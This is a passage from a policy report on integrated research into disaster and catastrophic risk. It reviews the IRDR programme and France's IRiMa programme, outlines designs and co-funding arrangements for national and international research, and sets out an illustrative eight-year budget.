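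Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the catastrophe literature. Many of the most productive have worked at four institutes: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. No journal covers the whole field. Jehn and colleagues, several of whom work at these institutes, recommend new journals and conferences, which would benefit them. But they published their data and code, so anyone can check the counts.

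### A global programme with a small office

In 2006 the International Council for Science, a federation of academies and scientific unions, set up a group to plan research on natural hazards. The group wanted a programme that would last at least a decade and integrate research across hazards, disciplines and regions. Disaster research had no internationally coordinated programme and no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the findings of climate science.

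IRDR was meant to fill the second gap, according to its own account of its first ten years (IRDR, 2021). Its sponsors were the Council, the Council's sister body for social science, and the UN's disaster risk office. The China Association for Science and Technology pledged €300,000 a year for ten years to run an office in Beijing.

The programme covered almost all natural hazards, from coastal erosion to solar storms and asteroids. It excluded war and industrial accidents, and included epidemics only when they followed a natural disaster. COVID-19 therefore fell outside the original plan, as IRDR more or less concedes.

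The plan had two main parts. Researchers would conduct forensic studies of recent disasters to find out why the damage was so great. They would also set up a network of sites in vulnerable communities and return to them for decades. They could compare the sites to see which ways of reducing risk worked and where.

In 2016 the sponsors asked an independent panel of seven to review progress. The panel's report, *Formative Review of the Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR) Program* (2016), is credited to the International Science Council, which the two science sponsors formed when they merged in 2018. The panel admired the original plan but found that the people running the programme had pared it down early on. They had started four separate projects, on forensic studies, disaster losses, how people interpret risk, and the state of integrated research, but never built the network of sites.

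A smaller programme might have been sensible, given how little money there was. But nobody revised the objectives to match, so the panel had to judge a modest set of projects against a very ambitious plan. The panel concluded that the programme would not meet its original objectives.

The projects did not even provide an example of integrated research. Natural and social scientists worked together only to a limited extent, and economists, lawyers and health researchers hardly took part. Several prominent interviewees told the panel that IRDR had been better at promoting integrated research than at demonstrating it.

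After six years the programme had 28 publications. Just over half of the people surveyed had read fewer than five of them, and 16% of those who knew the programme had read none. Respondents mostly rated its contributions between 2.5 and 3, where 2 meant it had made little difference and 3 meant a noticeable contribution among many others.

IRDR did have some successes. Several databases of disaster losses adopted its definitions, including one that at least 30 countries use. Well-known scientists linked to the programme also helped raise the profile of science in the Sendai Framework, the UN's 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk. But the panel's interviewees disagreed about whether IRDR had added anything to what these scientists would have done without it.

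Much of the trouble came from how the programme was run. Its scientific committee of volunteers set the direction, allocated money, led the research projects and then judged the results. Several executive directors said committee members had pressed them to pay for trips that did little for the programme. The programme had four directors in six years.

Relations with the Chinese hosts were also poor. Some of the people involved had not wanted the office in China and kept it at a distance from the organisations that funded and housed it. In 2015 the director resigned and the sponsors held a crisis meeting, after which relations improved.

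Everyone the panel consulted agreed that the IRDR programme had raised too little money, and the panel found it unacceptable that nobody had made a concerted effort to raise more. According to a footnote, however, IRDR registered more than $4 million in income in 2011 and more than $6 million in 2012, with about half going to a single project each year. Other money went straight to the researchers' institutions. Nobody knew what the programme had cost, although people blamed its slow progress on a lack of funds.

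The panel was looking for things to improve, so its report probably dwells on faults. The panel still thought the programme worthwhile and recommended a separate governing board, proper fundraising and up to ten more years if progress was good.

IRDR then took a more modest step, adopting an action plan for 2018 to 2020, which its backers extended in 2020 to the end of 2021. In the ten-year account, its chairs wrote that the programme's mission was "far from being accomplished" and pointed to a new research agenda for disaster science. IRDR's office compiled that account to celebrate the programme's record, so it is weak evidence on whether the reforms worked.

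### France's Risks programme

France's national research centre (CNRS) leads IRiMa with the country's geological survey (BRGM) and Université Grenoble Alpes. CNRS's *National research programme Risks (PEPR IRiMa)* lists a budget of €51.9 million for 2023 to 2031. That averages about €6.5 million a year, more than twenty times what China pledged for IRDR's office.

The money comes from France 2030, a government investment plan that pays for research programmes in fields where France hopes to lead, most of them tied to a large change in technology, the economy or the environment. In *PEPR « Risques (IRIMA) » « Appel à projets »* (2024), the national research funding agency, ANR, explains the need for this programme by noting that disasters cost France more than $40 billion between 1998 and 2017 and that COVID-19 had increased the demand for safety.

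Two of the programme's six research themes are about methods, such as getting from raw data to a decision. Three are about places where several hazards overlap: mountains and coasts, industrial cities, and France's overseas territories. The last is about shared computing.

One project studies natural disasters that set off industrial ones. In Japan in 2011, for example, an earthquake caused a tsunami, which caused the nuclear accident at Fukushima. A seismologist or a reactor engineer working alone would have seen only part of that chain.

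In *Plateforme d'aide à la décision pour la gestion des risques*, Grandjean (2024), one of the programme's three directors, describes how the money is divided.

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open calls for projects | €15 million |
| Projects on mountains, coasts, overseas territories, industrial accidents and society | €12.5 million |
| Research chairs and international exchanges | €9.6 million |
| Governance and bringing researchers together | €7.6 million |
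| Digital platform | €7.3 million |

The platform is the most concrete attempt at integration. It is meant to connect tools that different organisations already own, so that one tool's results feed into the next. In one planned sequence, people report damage after an earthquake or flood and one tool maps it. A second tool then models the natural hazard, a third estimates what nearby factories might release, and a bulletin is issued to the public.

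The programme tries to make disciplines work together through its open call. ANR offered €12 million in grants of €800,000 to €1 million, enough for 12 to 15 projects. Each project needed four to ten institutions with different expertise. Companies could join but received no money. The directors and one outside expert made the first selection, and an international panel judged the full proposals.

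Most of what the programme has published so far concerns staff, plans and meetings rather than findings. The mountain project, for example, has €2.5 million and 28 posts over eight years, and six doctoral students had started by May 2025. One was using the statistics of record-breaking events to trace how far glaciers had reached in the Alps, Himalaya and Andes. Another, partly funded by a mathematics programme, was studying how rock breaks up as frozen ground thaws. Eckert lists five pilot areas, from Mont Blanc to New Caledonia, where researchers will study several hazards together.

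Other parts of the programme are also young. The social science project held its first seminar only after the programme had been running for more than a year. One of its aims is to try out ways for scientists, officials and citizens to manage risks together, according to PEPR Risques (IRiMa)'s *Risques et sociétés à l'ère des changements environnementaux globaux*. UMI SOURCE's *PEPR IRIMA Integrated Research Insight into Climate Risks (IRICLIM)* describes a climate project that plans to map clay soils, improve measures of drought and anticipate wildfires. These plans are sensible, but it is too early to say whether the joint work will reveal anything that separate projects would have missed.

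The programme seems to involve the right people. CNRS's *Programme Risques (IRiMa) Journées scientifiques 2026* (2026) lists a discussion of research and public action with speakers from the City of Paris and the association of French mayors, and a session on the "challenges and difficulties" of building an integrated science of risk.

Eckert, Grandjean and colleagues (2024), who had spent six years trying to bring French risk researchers together, describe some of those difficulties in an earlier paper, *Vers une science du risque intégrée et structurée en France*. They say that researchers still work in silos. France has separate societies for geologists, earthquake engineers, toxicologists and statisticians, and separate networks for people who manage factories and people who manage rivers. Economists who price disasters for insurers have little contact with the scientists who study how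 disasters happen.

Funding was divided in the same way. ANR last held a call specifically for natural risks in 2009, then spread such projects across its other calls. The researchers asked for environmental risk to become a separate subject in the national research strategy, with its own review panel, but had not succeeded by June 2024.

They also say that the new funding leaves gaps. IRiMa deals with risks to society, so it leaves out many chemical and biological threats to ecosystems. It also could not take on many of the proposals researchers put forward. France has other new programmes on climate, forests, water and cities, each with some work on risk, and Eckert and colleagues worry that these could become silos too. They had campaigned for more money and better organisation, so they had a reason to stress what was missing. But one of IRiMa's own directors signed the paper a year after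 the launch, which makes the criticism more credible.

The programme does not appear to cover AI or synthetic biology as sources of danger. ANR's call mentions AI only as a tool to combine with physical models of hazards, and does not mention synthetic biology. The programme's list of threats includes technological and biological ones, so a project on engineered viruses might conceivably fit. But the call's themes are floods, earthquakes, landslides and the places they strike, so a specialist in gene synthesis would have trouble writing a proposal for it.

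### Nobody owns the whole problem

These two cases best support the common explanation that such programmes are scarce because no ministry or agency is responsible for the whole problem. In France, the ecology ministry handles prevention, the interior ministry handles emergencies and some prevention, and a third ministry handles research. Each can reasonably think that a study of all the risks in one valley is another ministry's responsibility. Eckert and colleagues add that the ecology ministry reports to the UN on disaster risk, which may encourage the view that risk is not a scientific problem.

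IRDR had the same weakness at the international level. Its founding documents made the sponsors, the committee and the director all responsible for raising money, but did not make clear who should lead. The sponsors mostly lent their names. Similarly, the coordinators of American nanotechnology safety research controlled no agency's budget.

A simpler explanation for IRDR's problems is bad management. It had four directors in six years, which would damage most organisations, whatever their subject. But the bad management persisted partly because nobody above the committee was responsible for correcting it, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

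IRiMa, however, is some evidence that a government can fund integrated research without first reorganising itself. Its money came from a national investment plan rather than from any one of the divided ministries, and the prime minister makes the final decision on which projects in the open call to fund. This is only one case, though, and its funding has an end date.

Divided responsibility can't fully explain why few integrated programmes exist either. Responsibility for climate change is also split among many ministries, yet governments have funded a great deal of research on it and set up the IPCC to assess the results.

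### Shared benefits and missing supporters

Another explanation, which extends Beckstead and Ord's point about free riding, is that knowledge about safety is a public good, so each country has a reason to let another pay for it. IRDR fits this explanation fairly well. It was supposed to benefit the whole world, and one Chinese association paid most of its central costs. The International Council for Science paid for one committee meeting a year.

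France, by contrast, is spending heavily on its own mountains, coasts and overseas territories, where French people will get most of the benefit. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Chinese pledge covered an office and IRiMa's budget covers research, but the difference is still in the direction the theory predicts.

But the International Council for Science had also run global programmes on environmental change, and the International Science Council's reviewers considered them successful, partly because scientists had volunteered their time. Free riding evidently does not always prevent such programmes from succeeding. It explains why there is too little research on global risks, but not why funders prefer studying one hazard at a time to integrated research, because research on a single hazard is also a public good. Britain, for example, spends far more on testing AI models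 than IRDR ever had for its office, even though other countries can read many of the results.

Research on rare disasters also has few advocates. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls this the tragedy of the uncommons. As Jehn and colleagues summarise, people pay less attention to dangers they have never experienced, and an enormous death toll moves them less than one person's story. The threat of prosecution also does little to deter someone whose actions would destroy the courts.

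A recent disaster seems to create support mainly for research on that kind of disaster and on others people remember. In 2020 the number of papers on pandemics rose, while every other part of the field stayed level or shrank and the total fell. COVID-19 probably drew researchers away from other catastrophes. IRiMa also came after the pandemic, and ANR's case for it starts with public demand for safety and the cost of past disasters.

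This could explain why the best-funded integrated programme covers floods and rockfalls but not engineered viruses. It does not explain IRDR's troubles, because floods and earthquakes happen every year, governments signed a major agreement on disaster risk while IRDR was running, and the reviewers thought conditions for raising money were good. AI is a different kind of exception, because governments set up testing institutes without waiting for a catastrophe. Evidently, rapid progress and some influential advocates can make up for the lack of a past disaster.

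### Reviewers, promoters and politicians

Researchers often blame peer review for the shortage of integrated programmes. A proposal that combines geology, law and statistics goes to reviewers who each understand only one of these fields, and each may find that part less original than a specialist's proposal. Eckert and colleagues describe a similar problem in France, where risk projects fitted neither calls for single disciplines nor calls on very broad themes such as sustainability. The rules of IRiMa's open call seem intended to correct this.

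The explanation is plausible, but the only evidence here is complaints from people seeking funding. To test it, a funder could compare the success rates of single-discipline and mixed proposals that reviewers consider equally sound, or send the same proposals to two kinds of panel. Peer review also had little to do with IRDR, whose main failure was that it hardly tried to raise large grants. Its committee members chose projects that suited their own interests and their institutions' existing funding, and those incentives favour familiar work even without peer review.

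Some funders also promote the technology whose risks they study, but this conflict of interest explains less than critics sometimes suggest. It fits nanotechnology, where one initiative was responsible for both safety research and promotion. It can't explain why research on natural hazards is fragmented, since funders have no interest in promoting those hazards. A government can also promote a technology and still fund its testing generously, as Britain's does with AI.

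The conflict might still influence which hazards an integrated programme includes. France 2030 is meant to build national strength in new technologies, so its managers have little reason to pay for a study that treats AI and synthetic biology as dangers. There is no sign that anyone deliberately excluded these two fields. IRiMa's leading organisations have long worked on landslides, floods and industrial sites, and researchers tend to propose what they know. Records of the proposals IRiMa rejected would show whether anyone had suggested a wider scope.

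Short-lived political support better explains why some programmes end than why so few begin. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding soon after a new majority took over Congress, and the Arizona centre's grants ran out. IRDR's Chinese backers, by contrast, promised ten years of funding, kept supporting the programme through a crisis and then extended it. The programme's problems were internal, and a longer commitment might even have prolonged them.

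### Whether integration is worth paying for

Sceptics argue that few integrated programmes exist because they add too little to justify their cost. A flood engineer and an avalanche specialist may not need a common science of risk, since they can consult each other when a problem involves both fields. If joint research were as valuable as its supporters say, insurers and governments would presumably be asking for it.

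IRDR gives the sceptics some support. It had respected scientists and a good subject, but after six years its own reviewers found no convincing example of the integrated research it was promoting. People who knew it well disagreed about whether it had added anything. Private companies took almost no part, even though insurers have a large financial interest in disasters.

However, IRDR barely attempted the integrated research it was set up to test. Its four projects ran separately, mostly without economists or health researchers, and nobody systematically approached the private sector. Its results are therefore little evidence of whether integration works, but they do show that it is hard to organise, which is a disadvantage in itself.

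The French figures give a rough idea of that cost. About 15% of IRiMa's budget goes on governance and bringing researchers together. If separate projects needed none of this spending, the remaining 85% would have to be about 18% more productive for the programme to match them. The required gain is probably smaller, because separate projects also need managers. But the 15% does not include the time researchers spend in joint meetings. The mountain project alone holds a steering meeting every month and a seminar every two months.

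There are good reasons to think that joint work sometimes meets this standard. Barrett's comparison of asteroid tracking and food storage showed that adding a second hazard can reverse the ranking of two measures, though the example was idealised. The Fukushima accident showed that hazards combine in practice. Neither example shows how often such links matter, which a funder needs to know before paying for a permanent programme.

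IRiMa could test fairly cheaply in its mountain areas whether integrated assessment leads to better plans. One team could assess a valley's floods, avalanches and rockfalls separately, while another assessed them together and included how residents and officials would respond. Each team would then recommend where to build and what to protect, without seeing the other's plan. If the integrated plan would clearly save more lives or money in several valleys, funders would have a good reason to pay for integration elsewhere. If the two plans were nearly always the same, sceptics of integration would be right, at least about mountain hazards.

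## How national research systems could organise integrated risk research

A government that decides to try integrated risk research must choose who will run it. It could ring-fence part of each technology's research budget, fund a university centre, or ask several public research bodies to lead a national programme. It could also give the work to an institute inside government, or join a network of national programmes with a common secretariat. Working examples of all five designs exist, but most cover a single technology or exclude emerging technologies.

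### Five designs

| Design | Who sets the agenda | Who pays | How results reach decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced funding | The agency that funds the technology | The technology's own research budget | Mostly through publications and advisers |
| University centre | Its director, within the terms of a grant | A research funder or donors | Through personal contacts and invited advice |
| Joint national programme | Directors from the lead bodies, within an approved plan | A national research or investment fund | Through officials who take part in projects |
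| Government institute | Ministries, often through a contract lasting several years | The state | Directly, since regulators are its clients |
| Network with a secretariat | Funders who agree on common themes | Each country's own funders | Through each member's own ministry |

Ring-fenced funding is the easiest to start, because the government only has to reserve part of an existing budget. The genome programme has reserved a share of its budget since 1990. But the amount depends on how much the government spends on developing a technology, regardless of how dangerous it is. A 5% share yields €8 million a year only if the technology's annual budget is €160 million, so risk research on a very dangerous technology with a small budget would get almost nothing. Research on links between technologies would get no funding unless the government moved part of every reserved share into a common fund.

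This design usually fails because the agency promoting the technology also decides what counts as risk research. Maynard's recount of the nanotechnology budget showed how much that can inflate the reported spending on risk research. An outside auditor who checked the list of projects each year would offer some protection against this.

Academic freedom makes a university centre independent, so its staff can publish findings that a ministry dislikes. A centre is also a good place to bring local researchers together. The Risk Institute at Université Grenoble Alpes, for example, helps the university's researchers prepare joint proposals and is their local contact for the French national programme. But officials don't have to listen to a university centre, and it usually lasts only as long as its grant or its donors' interest, as happened in Arizona.

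In a joint national programme, no single institution has full control. According to Villieras, such programmes in France have budgets of €20 million to €150 million and last five to ten years. Each lead body appoints a director. The programme starts with projects that the lead bodies planned in their original bid, and open calls can add others later.

This arrangement favours insiders. In the French risk programme's open call, ANR barred members of the committee that made the first selection from coordinating a project but let them lead a partner's team. An international panel then judged the full proposals by itself, which helps limit that advantage. The most likely failure is that each partner takes its share of the money and carries on with its usual work.

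An institute inside government can inform decisions most directly. The American workplace safety institute, for example, used its own measurements to recommend exposure limits for nanomaterials. The French state directs Ineris, its institute for industrial risk, through a contract that runs from 2026 to 2030 and covers 13 areas of activity. Ineris has experimental facilities, so it can test a doubtful claim, which the Office of Technology Assessment could not do.

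A minister can delay an unwelcome report from such an institute, so the institute needs a legal right to publish and a board with outside members. A long contract also makes it hard for the institute to respond to surprises. *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks* (2019), a University of Cambridge press release, lists slow reactions to new issues, a lack of technical expertise and "failure of imagination" among the weaknesses of public administrations. An institute can supply the expertise, but if its contract commits all its funds in 2026, it will have trouble taking up a danger first noticed in 2028.

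SAF€RA, a network of European bodies that fund research on industrial safety, is a good example of the last design. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, covers the network's first three years. In that time, 22 partners from 11 countries agreed on common themes, held two joint calls and funded 16 projects. Members kept control of their own money, and some also paid for projects that the joint panel had not recommended but that mattered to their own countries.

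The network continued after its EU grant ended in 2015, which few programmes in this field have managed. But its members said work with industry needed improvement, and they could not tell whether factories had become safer. Networks can also be too close to their sponsors. According to the International Science Council's *Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR)*, the council helps approve the programme's strategy and budgets and appoints its reviewers. The 2016 review panel was still highly critical, but a less confident panel might not have been.

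A country can combine these designs. Ineris is a partner in the French national programme and also coordinated two of SAF€RA's first 16 projects.

### What earlier programmes cost

| Programme | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster risk office in Beijing | €3 million | 10 years | €0.3 million |
| Arizona centre, first grant | $6.2 million | 5 years | $1.2 million |
| SAF€RA, first two calls | €3.7 million | 3 years | €1.2 million |
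| French risk programme | €51.9 million | 8 years | €6.5 million |
| EU disaster calls, 2023 to 2026 | €111.5 million | 4 years | €27.9 million |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the Beijing money paid to run an office, while the EU money supports research teams in many countries. Still, the efforts have been small. An industry platform estimated that Europe was spending €80 million to €100 million a year on industrial safety research before SAF€RA, so the network's joint calls amounted to less than 2% of that spending.

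The French programme's yearly average has also fallen. Ineris' *France 2030*, which announced the award, listed about €52 million over seven years, or €7.4 million a year. CNRS now lists almost the same sum over eight years.

### How countries can pay together

Two of the three main ways to pay for a project that involves several countries differ in who pays the researchers. In what ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, a guide for European research partnerships, calls a real common pot, all the funders send money to a central office, which pays the winning teams. In parallel national funding, or a virtual common pot, the funders review the proposals together, and then each pays only its own country's researchers.

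Suppose countries A, B and C each contribute €1 million, and every project involves two countries and costs €0.5 million in each. The two best projects both involve A and B, and the third best involves A and C. With parallel funding, A has no money left after the first two, so the third fails even though C has spent nothing. A common pot would pay for all three, but C's finance ministry would have some reason to object, because C would have contributed €1 million and got back only €0.5 million, while A's researchers would have received €1.5 million.

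The EU sometimes adds its own money, part of which fills such gaps. In this example, €0.5 million would cover A's share of the third project, and C would pay the rest. ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode* advises funders not to insist on equal shares of the EU money, since that would prevent it from filling the gaps.

The third way is to let one funder act as lead agency. Science Europe's *Weave* describes such an agreement for projects involving two or three European countries or regions. A team applies to one funder, which evaluates the proposal under its own rules. According to SNSF, the Swiss national funder, the other funders then endorse the decision and set their own contributions. Science Europe reports that German, Austrian and Swiss funders first tried this among themselves.

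A single evaluation helps proposals that mix disciplines, because a second panel could reject what the first approved. However, researchers choose their own subjects and no money is reserved for risk research, so a study of linked hazards has to compete with proposals from unrelated fields such as astronomy and medieval history.

A common pot of money seems best for resources that no single country would pay for, such as a shared archive of incidents. Parallel funding suits larger sets of projects, and a lead agency would work well for two neighbouring countries that share a river or an electricity grid.

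### The 2026 call on disruptive technologies

SSHRC's *2026 International Joint Initiative for Research Harnessing Disruptive Technologies* describes a parallel funding call that Canadian funders are running with partners from Europe, Africa, Asia and Brazil. The call covers 20 countries and territories. Its stated aim is to use disruptive technologies to solve global problems, especially those in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

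Teams may also study how a technology affects society or the economy. Independent Research Fund Denmark's *Pre-announcement* invites research that "harnesses or studies" disruptive technologies. A risk project could therefore apply, but the scoring does not favour it, because a quarter of the marks depend on how much social change the project is likely to bring about. A team testing whether a technology is safe cannot promise much change, particularly if it finds that the technology is safe.

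The call requires each team to combine at least two of three broad areas: natural science and engineering, health, and social science and the humanities. The funders strongly recommend including a social scientist or humanities scholar among the leaders. Applicants reviewed up to ten of each other's outlines, and a separate panel judges the full proposals, which were due on 3 November 2026. The funders expect to announce their decisions in March 2027.

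They will fund projects in order of rank, but will skip a project if one of its funders has run out of money, as in the example above. To reduce the waste, they planned to invite full proposals worth no more than three times each funder's budget. Funders can also drop out before parallel funding starts. An earlier SSHRC announcement included Spain and Peru, neither of which is on the final list, and warned that some funders had not yet confirmed their budgets.

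### The European Union's disaster calls

The EU's disaster calls are closer to integrated risk research. The European Research Executive Agency's *Disaster-resilient Society for Europe* lists €32.5 million for five topics in 2026. One topic covers hazards that combine or trigger each other, and CORDIS's *Multi-hazard approach and cumulative / cascading impacts* includes technological hazards in it alongside weather and earthquakes. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe* work programme gives this topic €8 million, enough for about two projects. The calls as a whole also cover industrial accidents, pandemics, terrorism and armed conflict.

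New technologies mostly appear in these calls as tools. Researchers can improve forecasts with AI, or build computer copies of a power network to test how it might fail. CORDIS's *Designing new ways of risk awareness and enhanced disaster preparedness* takes the same approach, apart from a reminder to consider the biases of AI systems.

The Commission does treat emerging technologies as a danger in another part of the same work programme. In 2027 it plans to spend €12 million on protecting critical infrastructure from physical threats, including swarms of hostile robots. Another €7.67 million is for research on people who gather public information, possibly with AI, to plan attacks on it. Both topics are about deliberate attacks. None of these topics would fund a study of how an advance in one emerging technology might make another more dangerous.

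Competition for EU grants is also severe. Researchers submitted 260 proposals for the €21.5 million available in 2025. If a typical project costs €3 million to €4 million, fewer than 3% could be funded, so a government cannot rely on these grants to sustain a national team.

SAF€RA's eighth call is a closer match for technological risk. According to Research Connect's *SAF€RA Eighth Joint Call Open to Applications*, one of its two topics is how management by algorithm affects workers' well-being and accident rates. But the whole call has a budget of only about €1.44 million.

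### Secrets, company data, careers and small budgets

Integrated research can produce hazardous findings even when every source is public. The European Commission warns that facts which seem harmless separately can together reveal the weak points of a power station or a water company. A team that maps how a failure would spread from a substation to a hospital is combining facts in this way. Publishing everything may help an attacker, but keeping everything secret prevents other scientists from checking the team's work.

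One solution is to agree before a project starts which results might be dangerous. The team could then publish its methods and general conclusions, and give the exact locations only to the regulator and a second team with security clearance. Neither the researchers nor the ministry should have the final say on what stays secret, since the researchers want to publish and the ministry may want to hide an embarrassing result.

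Security rules also limit who can work together. Institutions based in China cannot take part in the EU's disaster calls, so an office like IRDR's in Beijing would be ineligible. Canada will not fund research that advances a sensitive technology if anyone on the team has links to a foreign military or security institution that could threaten Canada's national security.

Companies often hold the best records of near misses and have little reason to share them. The French open call does not pay companies, whereas the EU's topic on physical protection requires at least three practitioners, such as infrastructure operators and public authorities, to be full partners in the grant. Paying companies probably makes them more willing to help, but they can still choose what to reveal.

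Where the law already requires companies to report incidents, a regulator could let approved researchers study the reports in a secure room and publish results without naming the companies. Without such a law, a research programme has little power to get this information from companies, as the EPA found when it asked nanomaterial makers to volunteer information. To study unreleased AI models, a programme would do better to work with an AI institute that already has access to them.

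Interdisciplinary careers are difficult because a researcher who combines hydrology and law, for example, may not fit either department's idea of a good candidate. Training helps only at the start of such a career. According to CORDIS, the European programme ProSafe is training 12 doctoral students in process safety, engineering and machine learning. But in an eight-year programme, a student who begins a four-year doctorate at the start of the second year has only three years left after graduating. A programme therefore needs posts that universities agree to keep after it ends, with people from both disciplines deciding on promotion.

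Countries with small research budgets can join international projects but rarely lead them, and their teams are unlikely to choose the research question when their partners have much more funding. In the 2026 joint call, for example, a team in Ghana, Namibia or Zimbabwe can receive up to C$125,000 per project, while Canada's main fund offers up to C$1.5 million.

There are some ways around this. The Nordic countries apply through a shared body, NordForsk, which also covers places as small as the Faroe Islands. SAF€RA lets some institutes contribute staff time instead of cash. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Croatia take part in the European lead agency scheme, according to FNRS's *Weave* (2026), a presentation for Belgian researchers. A small country might keep two or three specialists to follow research abroad and spend the rest of its research budget on its own weak points, which foreign researchers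 have little reason to study.

### An illustration: €8 million a year for eight years

In this illustration, which uses assumed figures, a mid-sized country has €64 million to spend over eight years. It chooses a joint national programme because that design brings disciplines together most easily. A university, a public health institute and an engineering laboratory lead the programme.

| Use | Average per year | Eight years |
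|---|---|---|
| Open calls for mixed teams | €2.4 million | €19.2 million |
| Core team of about 12 people | €1.2 million | €9.6 million |
| Research posts and doctoral students | €1.2 million | €9.6 million |
| Long-term monitoring and incident records | €1.1 million | €8.8 million |
| Joint projects with other countries | €0.8 million | €6.4 million |
| Questions from regulators | €0.5 million | €4.0 million |
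| Administration and a secure data room | €0.5 million | €4.0 million |
| Evaluation | €0.3 million | €2.4 million |

The core team would work out which risks are likely to affect each other, and so which pairs of fields need joint research. It would not test AI models itself, because Britain's AI institute spends roughly ten times the whole programme's budget each year. The open calls, in years one, three and five, would each pay for eight four-year projects at €0.8 million per project.

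A nine-member board would govern the programme: two natural scientists or engineers, two social scientists, two regulators, an emergency planner, someone from local government, and a chair from abroad. A parliamentary committee would approve the members for fixed terms. Members could not apply for the programme's money, to avoid conflicts of interest like those on IRDR's committee. Ministries that promote a technology could attend meetings but not vote.

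**Stopping rules.** The board would review each project after 18 months and end it if researchers from different disciplines were still working separately. It would also end a project early if the danger turned out to be small, but the researchers would keep their salaries until their contracts ran out. Otherwise they would have a strong incentive to keep finding reasons for concern.

A regulator could submit a question with the date of the decision it has to make. Its officials would record their plans before and after reading the answer. They could reject a warning, but would have to explain why in public within three months. The programme would cap funding for these questions because urgent requests could otherwise take it over, as current business has done at the US Government Accountability Office.

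About half of the money for joint projects with partners abroad would go to calls with parallel funding. The rest would pay for lead-agency projects with neighbouring countries and a small contribution to a shared incident archive. Before joining a call, the board would check that a project could succeed whether it found a technology dangerous or safe.

In year four, a foreign panel would decide whether the programme should continue, using evidence that the board had planned from the start to collect. In eight places, such as ports or hospital networks, the programme would compare assessing risks jointly with assessing them separately, as IRiMa could do in its valleys. Judges would choose the better plan without knowing which method had produced each one.

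The pass mark matters a lot with only eight comparisons. If joint assessment were no better than separate assessment, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and the joint plans would win at least six about 14% of the time. If joint plans were better in 80% of places, they would win at least six about 80% of the time. Requiring seven wins would reduce the chance of passing a useless method to about 4%, but a method that was better in 80% of places would fail half the time. Six is a reasonable choice because closing a useful programme would waste the team that the country had spent four years building. The judges would still have to rely on estimates of the harm each plan would prevent, since few of these places will have a disaster in time to test the plans.

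The panel would also count how often officials changed their plans after reading an answer, and check whether something else explained the changes. Before the programme began, the board would set the minimum number of changes needed to pass. If the programme passed both tests, it would continue in full, and if it passed only one, only the successful part would continue. If it failed both, it would close, keeping about €9 million to finish existing projects, support the remaining students and continue the monitoring. The treasury would get back about €22 million, and the universities would take over the research posts as they had promised.

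The core team, administration and evaluation take a quarter of the budget, compared with about 15% for coordination at IRiMa. The rest of the programme would therefore have to be about a third more productive than separate projects to match their results on the same total budget. The required gain would be somewhat smaller if the core team's own findings were useful.

### How each view would change the plan

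Supporters of the first view would probably object that this plan gives the public almost no role. They would want citizens on the board and perhaps €1 million a year, partly from the core team's budget, for citizens' panels and for social scientists in laboratories. The laboratory work would be fairly cheap, as STIR's American grant was about $540,000. They would also let participants question a technology's purpose, even if it seemed safe.

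Those who see anticipation as a function of government might move the core team into the prime minister's office and spend €2 million a year on regulators' questions instead of €0.5 million. Ministers would have to respond to the programme's findings before setting their budgets. More of the research would then inform decisions, but the team would find it harder to criticise the government.

People who want a dedicated science of risk would give the core team more money to compare dangers, and would reserve most open calls for research on AI, engineered pathogens and other possible causes of a global catastrophe. They would distrust the test in year four, because a method that adds little to a port's flood plan might still help researchers find a link between two catastrophic risks. They would also put more money into a common pot with other countries, since those countries would share the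 benefits.

Sceptics would disagree about what to do instead. Nordmann would probably keep the studies of existing products and current research plans but remove anything that depends on imagined devices. Polanyi would let researchers choose their own subjects in the open calls. Followers of Wildavsky might close most of the programme, keep the monitoring and incident records, and spend the savings on things that help in almost any emergency, such as spare hospital beds and backup power.
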